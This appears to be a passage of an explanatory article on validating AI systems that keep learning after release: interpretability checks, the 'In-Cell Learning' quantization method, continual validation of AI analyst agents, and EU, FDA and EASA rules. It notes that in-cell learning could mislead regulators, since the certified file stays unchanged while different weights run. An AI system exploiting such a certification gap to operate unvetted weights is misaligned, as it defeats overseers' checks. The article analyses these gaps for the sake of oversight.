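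The Initiative also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could replace some testing of behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's answers changed. But existing methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through millions of updates. Even an intact feature would be weak evidence that the model still refuses if the model had learned something new that bypasses it.

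### A file that stays the same

*In-Cell Learning* describes a way to teach a released model new facts without changing the file that testers evaluated. It relies on quantization, which stores each weight in fewer digits to save memory. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and a shared scale converts each code into a number.

Suppose the possible values are 0.1 apart, so that the file stores every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 as 0.2. This interval is the weight's cell. Training may move the weight from 0.2 to 0.23 but not to 0.26, because 0.26 would round to 0.3. The method ensures this with a formula:

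weight in use = stored value + M × tanh(z)

Training adjusts z. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and M is small enough to keep the result inside the cell, so rounding the weights in use always gives back the original codes. The additions are in a separate file, and an operator can subtract them to recover exactly the model that the testers examined.

Liu, Lu and their co-authors tried the method on published versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma. The models learned 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts, and the codes stayed intact. In a longer trial, they taught a model with 8 billion weights six sets of facts in a row, repeating earlier material along the way. At the end, the model remembered at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it became worse at learning, and its score on new material fell over the six sets from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and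 from 0.818 to 0.447 in another.

The cells also fill up, so the operator makes room by rounding the weights again and issuing a new file, which the researchers treat as a new major version. In their runs, the new rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes and lowered scores on four standard tests by an average of 0.8 points.

The certified file survives, but the certificate doesn't cover the model that people use. The researchers don't claim that the original validation carries over, and one of their failed runs shows why it couldn't. Every weight in that run stayed inside its cell and moved very little, yet the model became useless. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, reached 2.1 million, compared with about 28 for a working model on the same kind of text.

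The method provides an exact record of each change and an exact way to undo it. But it could also mislead a regulator or customer who identifies a model by its file, because the approved file would be unchanged while the system ran with different weights. Any certificate for such a system would have to list the additions as well as the file.

### Continual validation

None of these methods limits the chance that a bad version is accepted at some point in a system's life. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents one that does, for a narrow class of systems. The analysts are AI agents that examine data and reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance in the same way as the original. The method is meant to limit false yeses, which statisticians call Type I errors. A single change to an agent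 can greatly affect how often these errors occur. In earlier research that the paper cites, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised one agent's false positive rate on a benchmark from 8.2% to 78%, when the target was 10%.

In continual validation, a developer or the agent itself may propose any update. The validator then follows the same steps every time:

1. It freezes the proposed version.
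2. It simulates new data sets in which the right answer is known to be no, under a range of scenarios. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, of whom 10% drop out.
3. It counts how often the new version answers yes, and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each scenario.
4. It releases the version only if every bound lies below a set level.

New simulated data prevent the agent from adapting to a fixed test. To stop luck from accumulating over many updates, the validator demands more confidence each time. Suppose the developer accepts a total probability δ of 0.5% that a bad version is ever released. Leaving aside a small reserve for the reference method, the validator allows update number r a share of

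δ_r = 6δ / (π² × r²)

The first update gets a share of 0.304%, the second a quarter of that and the tenth a hundredth of it. The probability of ever releasing a bad version is at most the sum of these shares. That sum never exceeds 0.5%, however many updates there are, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6.

For a target error rate of 5% per decision, the validator uses a slightly lower level:

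(0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0452

A decision can then be wrong either because a good version makes one of its permitted errors or because validation has failed, which happens in 0.5% of cases. The total probability of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

The strictness increases with each update, but the number of simulations needed rises only with the logarithm of the update number. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a version whose true error rate is two percentage points below the level needs about 5,900 simulated data sets per scenario at the first update and about 14,900 at the 144th.

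Continual validation was tested on two agents, one for drug equivalence and one that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. When every update was deployed without validation, the error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With continual validation, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. Statistical power here is the ability to say yes when yes is right. The agents still kept 82% and 96% of the power that a developer with near-perfect knowledge of each version would have achieved.

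The guarantee holds only if somebody can simulate cases whose right answer is known and the real case matches one of the simulated scenarios. The version must also stay frozen from validation until the next approved update, so the method suits a system with separate checkpoints and can't cover one that learns between decisions. The guarantee limits only false positives, so an update that misses more drugs that really are equivalent can still pass.

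The simulation is the main obstacle for a general chatbot. A statistician can generate data in which two drugs differ by a known amount, but nobody has a program that generates everything people might ask a chatbot and reliably judges each answer. A developer could apply the same accounting to a fixed type of request, such as requests for malware, but the lifetime guarantee would cover only requests that resemble the generated ones.

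Another result in the same paper may be more widely useful. If an agent can choose only from a fixed set of analyses, the validator can test a rule that returns yes whenever any of them would. The agent's error rate can't be higher than that rule's, whichever model makes the choice. The developer can then swap the model or rewrite its instructions without a new validation, as long as the set of analyses stays the same.

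### What the EU requires

The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) includes in its definition of an AI system that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the law covers both frozen systems and those that keep learning. The recitals (introductory notes) of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explain that adaptiveness refers to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use".

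The Act's most important duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether somebody can repay a loan. If such a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The bank whose records leave out the applicants it rejected has this kind of feedback loop.

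Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before release and a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. One assessment can therefore cover a range of future versions, as long as the provider has specified that range. The Act sets no numerical limit on the range, such as a maximum KL divergence. For many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the range may get no outside review before release.

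Providers must also monitor their systems after release. A recital of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that "continue to 'learn'" in use.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

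The Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recruitment program released in November 2027 could update its weights every day for years without anyone altering its design in the usual sense. The amended text doesn't specify whether such learning ever counts as a significant change in design.

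### Medical devices in the US and aircraft in Europe

The FDA distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms before the EU law did, and its rules for planned changes are more detailed. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A maker of software that detects eye disease might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new cameras and promise to release the retrained version only if it still finds 90% of cases in a reserved test set. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

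The guidance allows both automatic changes and changes that engineers make by hand, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals. In principle, a manufacturer could therefore get approval for a device that learns in use. The manufacturer would have to show in advance how the device will test each change, which is much easier for monthly retraining than for an update after every patient.

Both the FDA's plans and Article 43 replace approval of one fixed version with approval of a procedure. The quality of the tests in that procedure then matters more than the original evaluation. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would let small losses accumulate, as the 144 did.

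Aviation has been more cautious. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers models that manufacturers train in advance and freeze before approval. It excludes learning in operation, so it offers no route to approval for a system that learns in flight, though later rules could add one. The EU's 2026 amendment instructs the authorities to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the article on feedback loops, when they write certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

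### Memory and instructions

The EU AI Act's definition and recital on adaptiveness refer to a system that changes and don't mention weights, so they cover more than changes to weights. A recruitment agent that writes notes on past applicants and reads them before judging the next one changes while in use, and its outputs become its later inputs, almost exactly as Article 15 describes. The article should therefore apply to it, although a provider could argue that an agent with a frozen model doesn't "continue to learn". If an operator rewrites the agent's instructions and the system no longer meets the requirements, that can be a substantial modification, since the Act defines the term as a change to the system.

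The FDA calls an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input. A diagnostic program with a frozen model and a growing file of notes is therefore locked only if its input includes the notes as well as the new scan. This classification may matter little in practice, because a change to any part of a device needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it.

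An ordinary chatbot generally falls outside all of these rules, because it is neither a medical device nor part of an aircraft, and answering general questions is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. Goemans and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, includes monitoring after release. The memory features that millions of people use therefore face much looser requirements than a hospital's image classifier, even though those features change far more often.
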